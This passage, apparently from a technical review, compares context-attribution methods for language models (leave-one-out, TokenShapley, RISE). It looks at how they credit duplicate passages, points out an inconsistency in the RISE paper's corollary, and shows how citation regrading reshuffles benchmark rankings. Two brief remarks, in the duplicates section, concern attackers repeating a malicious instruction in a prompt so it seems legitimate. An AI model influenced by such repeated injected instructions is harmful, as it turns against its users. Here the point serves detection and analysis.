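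After training, scores fell for the three methods that measure changes in the probability of the response, but hardly changed for the fourth, TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal vectors. The rankings also changed, with an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training can change more than what a model knows, which may explain some of these differences.

The researchers then tried to use the scores to tell which passages the models had already learned. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. This is understandable, because a low score can mean that the model already knows the content, that another passage repeats it, or that the passage is irrelevant.

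They argue that a faithful method should give a supporting passage a high score whether or not the model already learned its content in training. But a low leave-one-out score is correct if the goal is to measure whether removing the passage would change the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call scores of this kind contributive and distinguish them from corroborative ones, which measure whether a passage supports the statement. Running the model without any passages can show whether a low score could be due to what the model learned in training. If it gives the same answer, the scores are weak evidence of how well the passages support that answer.

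### Credit for duplicates

Researchers disagree about what score a duplicate should get. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repetition should earn no credit. Otherwise a repeated passage could look like several independent sources, and an attacker could make a malicious instruction seem more legitimate by repeating it. Their method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by the information it gives about the output T once the rest is known:

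$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid \text{all other parts})$$

It then divides each value by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.

The paper explains the idea with directions to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to turn right. The traveler turns left. According to the paper, A should get the credit and B almost none. But the formula gives both zero, because each adds nothing once the other is included. The paper states this in a corollary about exact duplicates.

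The corollary also contradicts another of the paper's results, that adding a redundant part leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. If A is the only source, it has a positive score. Adding an exact copy of A should leave that score unchanged according to the redundancy result, but reduce it to zero according to the corollary. The corollary is correct for this formula.

Dividing each score by the total can make the error worse. If A and B both score zero and the only nonzero score is a tiny positive one for an unimportant line in the prompt, that line gets 100% of the credit.

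The experiments also do not show that RISE has an advantage over leave-one-out. In a test on 30 prompts with GPT-2, the two methods had the same results on both measures, to the last reported digit. On another measure, for how much credit splits among duplicates (lower is better), RISE scored 0.50 and an attention-based method scored 0.29.

Two identical passages, either of which is enough for an output of 1, show how the possible rules differ:

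| Rule | A | B | Predicted fall, A removed | Predicted fall, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit (leave-one-out, RISE before division) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All credit to the first copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares (Shapley value, linear fit) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Credit to the group | 1 for A and B together | | none | 1 |
| **Actual fall** | | | **0** | **1** |

No pair of single scores predicts both removals correctly, but leave-one-out scores and the group's score together do.

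Equal shares make sense for dividing a fixed reward, such as a payment to the publishers whose articles an answer draws on, but they encourage duplication. If one publisher supplies two copies of a fact and another supplies one, each copy gets a third, so the publisher with two copies collects two thirds. Giving everything to the copy that appears first removes this incentive, but the result then depends on the order of the documents, which may be arbitrary.

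Crediting the group is best for checking whether an answer depends on a fact, or whether a repeated malicious instruction affected the output. RISE can also credit a group, since its formula works for several parts at once. For A and B together, it gives the full information of one copy. The paper divides this by adding the copies one at a time, so the first gets all the credit and the second gets none, as in the café example. Averaging over both orders gives the copies equal shares.

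Deciding what belongs in a group is difficult. The automatic search by Yuan and colleagues found only about half of the pages with copies. If one copy stays in the text, the group can still score zero. Groups that are too large are uninformative, because the group of all passages always accounts for the full effect of the context.

The same choice affects how benchmarks grade citations. In MMDocRAG, a model that cites one of two listed copies loses points for missing the other. Yuan and colleagues regraded 91 systems so that citing one copy was enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cited around five quotes per question, fell from 9th to 19th place. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that the benchmark's creators had trained for the task cited no more than two on average and rose from 20th to 4th.
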